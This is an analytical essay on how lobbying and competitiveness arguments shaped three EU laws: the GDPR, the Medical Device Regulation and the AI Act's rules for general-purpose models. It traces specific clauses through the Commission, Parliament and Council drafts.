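The civil liberties committee led Parliament's work, with Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, as rapporteur. Members tabled more than 5,300 amendments across the committees. Lobbyplag, the activist project that caught members copying lobbyists' sentences, rated the civil liberties committee's amendments by their effect on privacy. It judged 1,263 weaker than the Commission's text, 953 neutral and 943 stronger. Members of the centre-right, liberal and conservative groups mostly tabled weakening amendments, while Greens, social democrats and the left mostly tabled strengthening ones.

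The count fairly reflects the mood among members in early 2013, but it is a poor measure of lobbying. Privacy activists rated the amendments, each amendment counted once whether it deleted a right or adjusted a phrase, and a member may propose weakening a clause without a lobbyist's help. Most of these amendments also never became part of Parliament's position.

Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing on Lobbyplag's data, describes copying in three other committees. Three British Conservatives, one in each committee, tabled the same amendment on fines, and parts of it matched the American Chamber of Commerce's draft word for word. The amendment would have reserved higher fines for cases such as repeat offences and treated a company's efforts to comply as a reason for leniency. Lobbyists' text appeared in 23% to 25% of the amendments these three members tabled. Other members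 copied an Amazon and eBay draft on the clause about imbalances of power.

The briefing warns that the percentages are partial and that members often take text from outside groups because they lack expertise of their own. Some members went further than the lobbyists had asked. The European Banking Federation wanted companies to be free to choose whether to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors compliance from inside the company, but several liberal and centre-right members proposed deleting the provisions. Members who went further than the lobbyists probably did so out of conviction.

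Albrecht and the other groups' negotiators merged the thousands of amendments into 207. Few sentences copied from lobbyists survived, as Hildén's plagiarism check showed, but more of their ideas did. Parliament accepted a distinct legal category for "pseudonymous data", meaning data that cannot identify a person without separate information. It also presumed that profiling people with such data did not significantly affect them. IT companies had wanted looser duties for pseudonymous data, and the idea was easier to support because universities and other research bodies also stood to gain.

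### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was obtaining data from large American technology companies. Campaigners had been trying for a year and a half to restore the clause on foreign authorities, but according to the digital-rights organisation EFF, they had no realistic chance until the disclosures. Statewatch's *'Breakthrough' on EU data protection bill* recorded that the clause was back in Parliament's draft by October.

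Hildén draws on two studies of what had changed. The political scientists Kalyanpur and Newman argue that the disclosures influenced members indirectly, by making privacy a prominent issue. Activists and sympathetic members used that attention to press for stricter rules, and members who had sided with American technology companies now risked looking like defenders of surveillance. Lobbyists complained that this was unfair. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, publicly backed the regulation, and Reding hardened her position.

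Laurer and Seidl studied the public debate through discourse network analysis, which links people and organisations that make the same claims. Among 103 actors, the group supporting the regulation was smaller and more loosely connected than the group opposing it until June 2013, and larger and denser afterwards. Because the method covers only public claims, it cannot show what ministers thought in private, and some actors may have changed their language without changing their aims. The finding is still consistent with the reversal on the foreign-authorities clause, which is hard to explain any other way.

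Parliament adopted its position on 12 March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. It raised the maximum fine to €100 million or 5% of turnover, whichever was higher, and required companies to tell people whether they had given data to public authorities in the previous year. Yet Parliament also deleted the clause on imbalances of power and let companies rely on the legitimate interests of third parties as well as their own. Snowden's revelations had the most effect on clauses that the public could connect with spying, whereas few voters would have noticed a change to the definition of a legal ground.

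The disclosures also weakened the competitiveness argument. American firms had been telling Europeans that strict rules would harm Europe's economy, and after June 2013 politicians could answer that those firms had helped a foreign agency watch Europeans.

### The governments' text

The Council took until June 2015 to agree a position, and Hildén finds that Snowden's disclosures had little effect on it. In the first year of negotiations, a paper for ministers listed the governments' three main worries: the Commission's many powers to add detailed rules later, the law's application to public bodies, and "administrative burdens and compliance costs" (Council of the European Union, 2012). Only the last resembles a competitiveness argument, and it concerns domestic costs.

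The governments' main answer to the cost problem was a risk-based approach, under which several duties apply only where the use of data is likely to put people at high risk. A company would assess the risk itself, and would have to report a breach only if the risk was high, within 72 hours instead of 24. The American Chamber of Commerce and the European Privacy Officers Forum had explicitly asked for such an approach in the consultations, and several IT companies had suggested versions of it.

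The governments also replaced "explicit" consent with "unambiguous" consent, except for sensitive data such as health records. The Commission had chosen the stricter word because companies had been treating continued use of a service as consent. Advertisers' associations had asked for the distinction. The governments also changed the Commission's limit on how much data companies may collect from "limited to the minimum necessary" to "not excessive", as advertisers and data brokers had wished.

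Both phrases came from the 1995 directive, as did the reference to the legitimate interests of third parties, which the Council also supported. Lobbyists wanted to keep the wording their members already followed, but ministries had also applied it for years and had their own reasons to keep it. Comparing drafts can't separate these two motives.

The Council removed all but one of the 26 provisions empowering the Commission to add binding detail. It gave governments so much room to adapt the law that EDRi counted 48 exceptions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Annex to Opinion 3/2015* (2015), a side-by-side table of the drafts, shows a new paragraph that let each country keep or introduce more specific rules for public bodies. These changes went against multinational companies, which had wanted one rulebook, so governments' wish to keep national powers explains them better than lobbying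 does.

The Dutch group Bits of Freedom used freedom-of-information requests to obtain lobbying letters sent to its government, and found that the business federation VNO-NCW had written most often. The government's position resembled the letters in many places, but the group conceded that officials might already have held those views. Journalists have also described a close relationship between Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg and the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny. Neither account gives a minister's stated reason for changing a clause.

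### What the final law took from each side

Negotiators reached agreement in December 2015, Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Hildén graded each institution's text from 1 (highly opposed) to 5 (highly in favour) on eleven issues, including sanctions, transparency and data transfers abroad, and compared the results with two model positions, a "free data lobbyist" and a "data privacy advocate", to judge who had prevailed. He also traced ideas such as pseudonymous data from lobby papers into the drafts. He concluded that the final law resembled the Council's text more than Parliament's and that business interests had prevailed in many instances.

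The grades make four long texts comparable, but they depend on one researcher's reading, and a single grade can hide opposite changes within an issue. Like other measures of closeness, they tend to overstate influence. Hildén treats the results as evidence about positions and does not claim to identify which lobbyist succeeded. He found that multinational IT companies and digital-rights groups both had reasons to dislike the Council's draft, while national publishers and direct marketers gained most, so the firms that benefited were mostly not the ones facing global competition.

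The clauses themselves support Hildén's conclusion on consent, legitimate interests and national discretion. On other points the Council lost ground:

- It had wanted to let a company reuse data for an incompatible new purpose if its legitimate interests outweighed the person's. The final law allows such reuse only with consent or under a specific law.
- Companies must limit data to "what is necessary", which is close to the Commission's original wording.
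- They must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, a lower bar than the Council's "high risk".
- The clause on foreign authorities returned as Article 48. It refuses recognition to foreign orders that rest on no international agreement, but companies may still use the law's other grounds for transferring data.

The final law also dropped Parliament's separate category of pseudonymous data. It kept the Council's definition, which treated pseudonymisation as a process for protecting data and pseudonymised data as still personal. On this point, the Council gave industry less than Parliament had.

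The GDPR's maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, up from the 2% the Commission proposed. The maximum for lesser breaches is half that. Parliament had asked for 5% and the Council for 2%, so negotiators could settle on a number in between, which is harder to do with a definition. Public attention after the Snowden disclosures favoured a high figure, since a percentage is easy to understand.

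Fines and duties also affect different firms. Every small firm has to pay to keep records, and national business federations complain to ministries about it. A high maximum fine costs nothing to a company that obeys the law, and it mainly frightens the largest companies, many of them American. A European minister could therefore support it without seeming to burden local industry. No negotiator's public statements confirm this explanation, but it fits the pattern of the lobbying. Companies had fought the penalties and collective complaints much harder than the consent rules. They lost on the penalties but did better on collective complaints, which associations can bring without a person's mandate only where national law allows it.

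### The GDPR reopened

The Commission began to reopen the GDPR in May 2025, when it proposed to exempt firms with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records unless their use of data is likely to pose a high risk. The 2016 law already exempts firms with fewer than 250, but only for occasional, low-risk use, so few firms benefit. By then, critics of the GDPR could point to studies that found fewer new apps and less venture investment after it took effect.

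A much larger set of changes followed on 19 November 2025 in the digital omnibus's companion proposal on data rules. The main amendments would do the following:

- Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if someone else could.
- Companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, although people could object.
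- Companies would report breaches to regulators only if the risk was high, and within 96 hours.
- They could refuse requests from people who use the right to see their data for purposes unrelated to data protection.

The breach rule would bring back the threshold that the Council failed to secure in 2015, with a longer deadline. The new definition of personal data would depart from all the earlier drafts. In the Commission's 2012 text, data were personal if the organisation "or any other natural or legal person" was reasonably likely to be able to identify someone.

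The Commission openly tied the clause on AI to Europe's ability to compete, so competitiveness is the best-supported explanation for that clause. It defended the new definition of personal data as a clarification of case law. The Court of Justice had ruled in September 2025 that data stripped of names may not be personal for a recipient who cannot restore them. Opponents say the proposal goes well beyond the ruling.

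Those opponents include EDRi and noyb, the group founded by Max Schrems, who had helped to run Lobbyplag. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. Both supported the looser breach rule, however, which suggests that the current reporting duty produces more reports than regulators find useful. That is an argument about workability from officials with no stake in companies' costs.

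Parliament and the Council were still negotiating these amendments in December 2026, so the 2016 text remains in force on every point the omnibus covers.

### The clauses compared

| Clause | Commission, January 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Law of 2016 and outcome | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 2% of turnover (5% in the leaked draft) | 5% or €100 million | 2% | 4% or €20 million. Strengthened | Salience after Snowden; compromise between two figures |
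| Foreign authorities' data requests | No clause (strict clause in the leaked draft) | Clause restored | No clause | Treaty needed, with other routes open. Strengthened | Deleted for diplomatic reasons; restored after Snowden |
| Form of consent | Explicit | Explicit | Unambiguous; explicit for sensitive data | As in the Council's text. Narrowed | Return to the 1995 wording; advertisers' influence unproven |
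| Imbalance of power | Consent invalid | Deleted | Preamble only | Preamble only. Removed | Competitiveness argument unproven |
| Legitimate interests | The company's own | Third parties' too | Third parties' too | Third parties' too. Narrowed | Return to the 1995 rule; banks and IT firms asked for it |
| Reuse for an incompatible purpose | Allowed on most legal grounds | No general permission | Allowed for legitimate interests too | Only by consent or specific law. Strengthened | Parliament's resistance |
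| Reporting breaches to the regulator | All, within 24 hours where feasible | All, without undue delay | High risk only, within 72 hours | Within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely. Narrowed | Workability and cost |
| Small firms' records | Most firms under 250 staff exempt | No exemption by staff numbers | Under 250 staff exempt unless risk is high | Exempt only for occasional, low-risk use. Strengthened | Shift from size to risk |
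| Complaints by associations | Allowed without a mandate | Allowed | Mandate needed unless national law says otherwise | As in the Council's text. Narrowed | National discretion; banks' influence unproven |
| Commission's power to add rules | 26 provisions | Reduced | 1 provision | 2 provisions. Narrowed | Governments' wish to keep powers |

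## EU medical device law

Chemical companies had warned that EU rules would put Europe behind its rivals. Medical device makers instead argued that Europe was already ahead of the United States because its rules let new devices reach patients years earlier, and that a stricter law would give up that lead. Parliament and the Council nevertheless adopted a stricter law, the Medical Device Regulation, in 2017. They have since postponed parts of it several times, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting much of it.

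### How a device reaches the market

EU law sorts devices into four classes by risk, from class I (such as bandages and wheelchairs) through classes IIa and IIb to class III (such as heart valves and hip replacements). Manufacturers of class I devices normally judge their own compliance. Manufacturers of devices in the other classes hire a notified body, an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has authorised to check devices. The notified body examines the factory's quality system and the technical documents, including the clinical evidence, and issues a certificate. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

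In the EU, no public authority has to approve a medical device before it goes on sale. In the United States, a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), must approve new high-risk devices, and the maker normally has to show in clinical trials that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices take a faster route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

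The European system is quick partly because manufacturers can choose among many certifiers, called notified bodies, instead of all waiting for one agency. But manufacturers pay the notified body they choose, so a strict one can lose customers to a lenient one. Governments also supervised these bodies to different standards, which made leniency hard to correct.

### The PIP fraud

In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone that its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved. The fraud harmed thousands of women around the world, according to the European Parliament's *Medical devices* (2012), an official summary of the Commission's proposal for a new law. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before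 them.

The Commission proposed the new law on 26 September 2012. According to the legislative record on Parltrack, it was responding to the Council, which had asked in June 2011 for rules that would help innovation in the sector, and to Parliament, which had passed a resolution on the PIP implants in June 2012. The Commission therefore promised both better protection for patients and "rapid and cost-efficient market access", and presented the proposal as support for the industry's competitiveness.

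The PIP scandal made the old law hard to defend, but it is a weak argument for prior approval. The company changed the silicone after receiving its certificate, so a public authority reviewing the application would have seen the approved material, just as the notified body did. Surprise inspections are a better remedy. Eucomed, the device industry's European association, said so in 2013 and supported the unannounced factory visits that the Commission introduced that September under the old law.

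Metal-on-metal hip replacements, the other scandal of those years, are a better argument for checking the evidence before sale, because the design itself was at fault. Their parts shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue. But the American system was not clearly better, because the FDA had let many of these hips onto the market through its faster route.

### From scrutiny to prior approval

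Article 44 of the Commission's proposal would have made notified bodies report each new application for a class III device to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities. The committee would have had 28 days to ask for the notified body's preliminary assessment and another 60 to comment on it. The notified body would have had to wait for the comments and explain why it rejected any, but it would still have made the decision.

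Dagmar Roth-Behrendt, a German social democrat and Parliament's rapporteur, wanted much more public control. Her *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (Roth-Behrendt, 2013) removed the preamble's paragraph on scrutiny and proposed prior approval by public authorities instead. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, would authorise innovative implants and innovative devices that contain or deliver a medicine. National authorities would authorise the remaining class III devices and implants. She described both procedures as "swift".

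On 25 September 2013 Parliament's health committee voted for a compromise under which the medicines agency would designate "special notified bodies" to certify high-risk devices. A new committee of clinical specialists could select individual devices and review their clinical data, and the Commission would then adopt an opinion that bound the notified body. Eucomed's chief executive, Serge Bernasconi, called this "a PMA in disguise", after the FDA's premarket approval. He was partly right, because a public authority could have stopped any device the specialists selected, but most devices would have reached the market without a public decision.

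Parliament adopted this version on 22 October 2013 and confirmed it in April 2014 by 547 votes to 19, with 63 abstentions.

### The argument about delay

Eucomed had opposed Roth-Behrendt's plan from the start. In *No surprises in draft report on medical devices from Rapporteur Roth-Behrendt* (2013), the association warned that an American-style system would delay lifesaving devices by up to three years without making them safer. It named its campaign "Don't lose the 3", after the three years it said European patients would lose. By September it was warning of delays of three to five years.

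In *Rushed deal leaves patients and jobs in second place* (2013), its reaction to the committee vote, Eucomed predicted a "devastating financial blow" to 25,000 small and medium-sized device makers and less foreign investment. It put the cost of the committee's version at €10–25 billion, more than the industry's yearly research budget of €7.5 billion. It estimated from a survey of companies that bringing a new class III device to patients would cost a small firm an extra €17.5 million a year under Roth-Behrendt's plan and €2.5 million under the Commission's.

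These figures come from companies that expected to pay, and Eucomed published its €10–25 billion range without a calculation. The sevenfold difference between the figures for the two plans still shows which plan the industry feared more. Eucomed also wanted to replace the Commission's scrutiny procedure, which it said duplicated the notified bodies' work.

The argument about delay was stronger than the one about foreign rivals. Like REACH, the rules covered imports, and American companies also launched devices in Europe first, so Europe's lead was mainly in access to new devices. Delays could have deprived Europe of early clinical trials, doctors' experience with those devices, and investors who needed quick sales.

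Eucomed's favourite example was renal denervation, which treats severe high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys. Eucomed said the treatment was already saving lives in Europe while some 7 million Americans waited for it. In January 2014 the American manufacturer Medtronic announced that its trial of 535 patients, SYMPLICITY HTN-3, had missed its main goal because the treatment lowered blood pressure little more than a sham operation. Later trials of improved devices gave better results, and the FDA approved two in 2023. European patients had received the treatment years before Americans, but before anyone had shown that it worked.

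After the committee vote, Roth-Behrendt replied publicly that patients had to come first and that the industry was "quite unregulated", according to *European Parliament Passes Landmark Medical Device, IVD Reform Proposals* (2013), a report by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Critics also doubted that the medicines agency could handle the hundreds of high-risk devices that companies introduce every year. Erik Vollebregt, a device lawyer, called the committee's text "a compromise of compromises" that could not work effectively.

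### Why the governments refused a veto

When Council ministers discussed the law in mid-2014, many said it should preserve the competitiveness of EU industry as well as guarantee patients' safety. They disagreed about how much to check devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Governments gave reasons other than competitiveness for opposing the scrutiny clause itself. The Italian presidency reported in late 2014 that almost all delegations thought the Commission's scrutiny procedure would be impossible to apply. Many saw no need for such a check before sale, though some wanted one for class III implants. Most also objected to binding opinions from the Coordination Group, because these would make it a decision-making body. MedTech Europe, an alliance that included Eucomed, noted that many governments were worried about the mechanism's "unnecessary complexity".

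Concerns about workability and the governments' reluctance to create a new decision-maker therefore explain why the binding opinion was dropped better than competitiveness does. The industry's warnings about delay may have persuaded the delegations that saw no need for a check before sale, but the presidency did not record their reasons, so the influence of the competitiveness argument on the clause is unproven. The argument may have mattered more before September 2012, when the Commission was drafting its proposal, which already left out prior approval.

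After the 2014 elections the British social democrat Glenis Willmott took over as rapporteur. She accepted a review by an expert panel and presented it as one of the improvements in the agreed text. In April 2017 Parliament approved the Council's text without amendment, after voting 635 to 66 against a motion to reject it.

### What the expert panel can stop

Article 54 and Annex IX of the law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, govern the panel's review. The review covers class III implants and powered class IIb devices that put medicines into the body or remove them, such as infusion pumps. It does not cover class III devices that stay in the body only briefly, such as some heart catheters.

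Once the notified body has assessed the clinical evidence, it sends its report to the Commission, which passes it to a panel of independent experts. The panel selects cases by three criteria:

- The device or the procedure for using it is new and could have a major effect on patients' health.
- Scientific concerns have worsened the balance of benefit and risk for that category of device.
- Serious incidents with that category have become much more frequent.

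If the panel decides not to give an opinion, it must tell the notified body within 21 days. Otherwise it has 60 days to give one, and the notified body may go ahead if no opinion arrives by then. When the panel finds the evidence too weak, the notified body must, if necessary, advise the manufacturer to limit the device to certain patients, accept a shorter certificate or run further studies. The notified body can disregard the opinion if it justifies this in writing, and the Commission publishes the opinion and the justification.

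The panel can delay a certificate for 60 days and expose a notified body to criticism, but it cannot refuse or withdraw a certificate. National authorities can still restrict or ban a device after certification if they find it endangers patients. The panel does not review renewals, or modified versions of a manufacturer's own device that serve the same purpose and are no riskier.

Like the procedure the Commission proposed in 2012, the final version does not bind notified bodies. It covers fewer class III devices than the proposal did, but it uses independent specialists instead of national officials. It is stricter than the old law, which had no such general review.

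### Where the law became stricter

Most of the industry's public campaign concerned high-risk devices. Meanwhile, lawmakers tightened many rules that affect far more manufacturers:

- Notified bodies must employ enough qualified staff of their own and inspect factories without warning.
- Manufacturers must supply better clinical data and keep monitoring their devices after sale.
- Each device must carry a unique identifier, so that authorities can trace it through the supply chain.
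- Manufacturers must be able to pay compensation for faulty devices, and for foreign manufacturers the authorised representative in the EU shares the liability.
- Manufacturers must justify using substances that cause cancer, damage fertility or disrupt hormones above a set concentration in devices that enter the body.

The rule on compensation began in Parliament, which wanted compulsory insurance so that patients would not bear the loss if a manufacturer became insolvent. The Council softened this to a requirement for "sufficient financial coverage" in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

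Lawmakers also extended the law to some products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses and liposuction equipment. The Commission had wanted to cover them automatically, but under the final law the duties for each group begin only once the Commission has adopted technical specifications for it. Fifteen governments had supported including these products, and five had opposed it, mainly because of the extra work for their authorities.

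### The extensions of 2020 and 2023

The law was due to apply from 26 May 2020. That April, Parliament and the Council postponed it by a year because health authorities, hospitals and manufacturers were dealing with the Covid-19 pandemic. They kept the May 2024 deadline, by which every device certified under the old law needed a new certificate.

That recertification requirement caused far more difficulty than the expert panel. Governments had to reapprove every notified body under the stricter criteria, so fewer bodies had to examine more evidence for all existing devices. By October 2022 they had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, while more than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. The industry group Eucomed had itself asked in 2013 for strict, uniform criteria for notified bodies, which later helped create the backlog.

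In March 2023, lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Only manufacturers that applied to a notified body in time could benefit. The industry had campaigned for relief, and Citeline's *Council Of EU Supports Urgent MDR Action By European Commission* describes "an intense year of lobbying". But the reason given in the Council of the EU's *Council takes action to mitigate risk of medical devices shortage* was that European patients might lose devices that manufacturers could not certify in time.

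This argument is about whether the rules were workable. Ministers could see the backlog behind it in the notified bodies' figures, so they did not have to rely on companies' forecasts. Lobbying probably made them act sooner, but competitiveness does not explain the extension well.

Concern about shortages led to a further amendment in 2024, which gave makers of some diagnostic tests, covered by a sister regulation, more time to comply as well. The amendment also added a duty to warn in advance when the supply of a device might stop, according to Citeline's *MDR/IVDR Amending Document Finally Adopted*.

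### The proposal of December 2025

After these extensions the Commission concluded that more time would not solve the underlying problems. *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), reports that an evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks, uncertainty for companies and delays for patients. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed amending both regulations, with the stated aim of strengthening access to devices and the sector's competitiveness. It published the evaluation and an estimate of savings, but no impact assessment, reasoning that the law's key features would stay the same.

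The proposal would end the general five-year limit on certificates and replace it with periodic reviews based on risk. The old directives had also limited certificates to five years, so this change would go further than undoing the 2017 reform. Other changes would:

- ease the requirements for devices based on well-established technology;
- create special routes for breakthrough devices and for "orphan" devices, which serve few patients;
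- lower certification fees for very small and small manufacturers;
- involve experts from other countries and the Commission in supervising notified bodies;
- widen the expert panels' role as advisers;
- limit how far the AI Act applies to devices.

Some of these clauses clearly address practical problems with the law. Dropping routine renewals would free notified bodies' staff for new devices, and the route for orphan devices would help patient groups too small to justify the usual costs. Lower fees and faster treatment for breakthrough devices serve the industry's competitiveness more directly. Longer certificates serve both purposes. Closer supervision of notified bodies serves neither and makes the law stricter.

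In one sentence, MedTech Europe's *MDR IVDR revision a regulatory system at a crossroads* (2026) warned of disruptions for patients and said that companies were already moving investment out of Europe and that the EU was falling further behind other jurisdictions. Eucomed had said in 2013 that Europe led, so by the industry's account Europe had since lost its lead.

The Council of the EU reported in June 2026 that governments had broadly welcomed the proposal when their officials examined it that spring, but that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Several also feared that the lower fees would endanger notified bodies' finances, which would worsen the shortage of certifiers that the reform was meant to relieve.

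BEUC's *Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, proposed keeping the limit of up to five years on a device's first certificate and allowing an unlimited one only after a positive reassessment. A device's faults often appear only after years of use, which is a good reason to reassess it fully at least once.

Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December the Council adopted its general approach, the governments' joint negotiating position, which industry considered less generous than the committee's version. In *MDR-Reform*, the German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland welcomed the committee's version and estimated possible savings of €3.3 billion a year. Five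 days later, it criticised the governments for keeping a duty to recertify.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned after the committee's vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It repeated the warning in *Medizinprodukte*, a statement on the Council's position, and proposed lighter and cheaper checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality. Its members earn money from checks, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP. The proposal still deserves attention because it would save certifiers' time without lowering the standard for unproven manufacturers.

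### The clauses compared

| Clause | Starting text | Later versions | Adopted law or current state, and outcome | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of high-risk devices | National authorities comment on class III assessments (Commission, 2012) | Rapporteur: prior approval. Parliament: binding opinion in selected cases | Expert panel's non-binding opinion on fewer class III devices. Narrowed | Workability; governments' objection to a new decision-maker; competitiveness argument unproven |
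| Notified bodies | Stricter criteria and surprise inspections (Commission, 2012) | Parliament: in-house staff, plus special bodies for high-risk devices | Stricter criteria and adequate staff, but no special bodies. Strengthened | PIP fraud; industry support |
| Compensation for patients | No duty to hold cover (Commission, 2012) | Parliament: compulsory insurance | Financial cover in proportion to risk and company size. Strengthened | Protection against insolvent manufacturers |
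| Products without a medical purpose | Covered automatically (Commission, 2012) | Parliament: include devices for aesthetic purposes | Covered once specifications exist. Narrowed | Work for national authorities |
| Start of the law | May 2020 (law of 2017) | One-year delay in 2020 | May 2021. Postponed | Pandemic |
| New certificates for existing devices | By May 2024 (law of 2017) | Extension in 2023 | End of 2027 or 2028. Postponed | Too little certifier capacity; risk of shortages |
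| Length of certificates | At most five years (law of 2017) | Commission, 2025: no general limit. Council, 2026: some recertification stays | Five-year limit still in force. Unchanged so far | Workability and competitiveness argument together |

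## The EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes many of its mechanisms from product laws such as the medical device rules, including the CE mark and, for some systems, checks by notified bodies. Lawmakers sorted uses of AI by risk and banned a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for choosing job applicants or assessing crime suspects, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Companies that offer chatbots or tools for making deepfakes must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no duties on most other uses.

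The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no duties specific to general-purpose AI models. It classified AI systems by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model can be used for many different tasks. A company that turned one into a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, perhaps without knowing how the developer had trained the model.

### How the model rules entered the drafts

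In May 2022 French officials, who were then chairing the Council of the European Union, presented the other governments with requirements for general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Under the governments' joint position of December 2022, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted a secondary rule that national governments had to approve. The Council explained that this would give governments the final say, and it also mentioned technical feasibility. It didn't mention foreign rivals as a reason for the delay.

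OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before ministers adopted that position, and Parliament took up the question with much more urgency. In March 2023 its two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, suggested treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Conservatives objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament instead chose a separate set of duties for "foundation models", as general-purpose models were then called. It adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023).

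Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament (2023) adopted listed seven duties for every provider of a foundation model:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy;
- use only datasets that it has checked for suitability and bias;
- test the model throughout its development, with independent experts taking part in the evaluation;
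- limit energy use and make it measurable;
- write technical documentation for companies that build on the model;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or video, would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted data they had used. The duties would have applied to models of any size, including those released under open-source licences.

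### Two start-ups and the national champion argument

About 150 European companies responded in June 2023 with an open letter warning that Parliament's rules would open a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had become an adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring. O wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European large language models.

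Mistral had unusual access to government for a company with 22 employees. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), drawing on work by two other lobbying watchdogs, reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded and that President Emmanuel Macron hosted them for dinner. The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the German cabinet's retreat that August. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha asked lawmakers to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves, a position German ministers also took that autumn.

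The watchdogs are campaigners, and meetings alone don't show that ministers changed their minds, but France's record suggests that they did. In 2022 its officials had drafted requirements for general-purpose systems, and O, while still in office, had called for more regulation even if Europe ended up with a different framework from America's. By late 2023 France was leading the opposition to binding model rules. In between, it had gained a company, Mistral, that could plausibly compete with OpenAI. Mistral can't fully explain the shift, because ChatGPT had also raised the stakes for everyone, and Italy joined the opposition without having a leading start-up to defend.

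### What the American companies asked for

The large US companies had lobbied on the Act for years, mainly asking for the duties to fall on the companies that deploy AI in risky settings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes direct pressure, work through tech-funded experts and a late intervention by the US government. According to the group's *Byte by byte* (2023), senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with companies and trade associations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but soon withdrew the threat.

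Letters that the Swedish government released show more precisely what the companies wanted. Microsoft asked governments to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. Google and Microsoft opposed the copyright summary, and Google and Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the four-column format that trilogue negotiators use, with its own wording in the last column. In August 2023 the US government suggested that experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

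Few of these requests rested on competitiveness. Google's October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, is mostly about whether the rules would work in practice. Google argued that the computing power used in training is a poor measure of risk, because better algorithms can achieve the same performance with less of it and because two models of equal size may have had very different safety testing. It preferred tests of what a model can do, but conceded that these were not yet well established. It also warned of a shortage of qualified outside testers. Google thought a code of practice written with industry would handle these problems better than the law.

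Mistral could tell European ministers that their rules would help America, an argument that suited American companies but that they could hardly make themselves. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, people involved in the talks noticed that the big companies lobbied less towards the end, when Mistral was making the case for them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing makes the question reasonable, but it isn't proof, because Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

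### From the tiered plan to the breakdown

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023. By October, Council and Parliament negotiators were converging on a tiered plan, with light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. According to a report in Gulf News, the plan was meant to constrain the largest systems without overburdening start-ups. Parliament had therefore accepted before the crisis that most models would avoid most of the duties it had originally proposed.

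On 9 November, national officials in the Council's working party on telecommunications spoke against any rules for foundation models. In response, Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Other accounts place the walkout on the following day. *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that France and Germany led the resistance, arguing that the rules would hurt home-grown companies like Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German conservative member of Parliament, told IAPP that when he left the room he had put the Act's chances at 10% at best.

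The next European elections were seven months away, and both sides treated the trilogue planned for 6 December as the last realistic date for a deal. This deadline helped France, which could do without a deal, whereas Parliament's rapporteurs and the Spanish presidency badly wanted one.

In a two-page paper of 18 November 2023, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, France, Germany and Italy set out what they would accept. They made a competitiveness argument, saying they wanted European companies to emerge "in the global race of AI". They also opposed "un-tested norms" on grounds of workability, and held that the risks lie in the applications of AI rather than in the technology itself.

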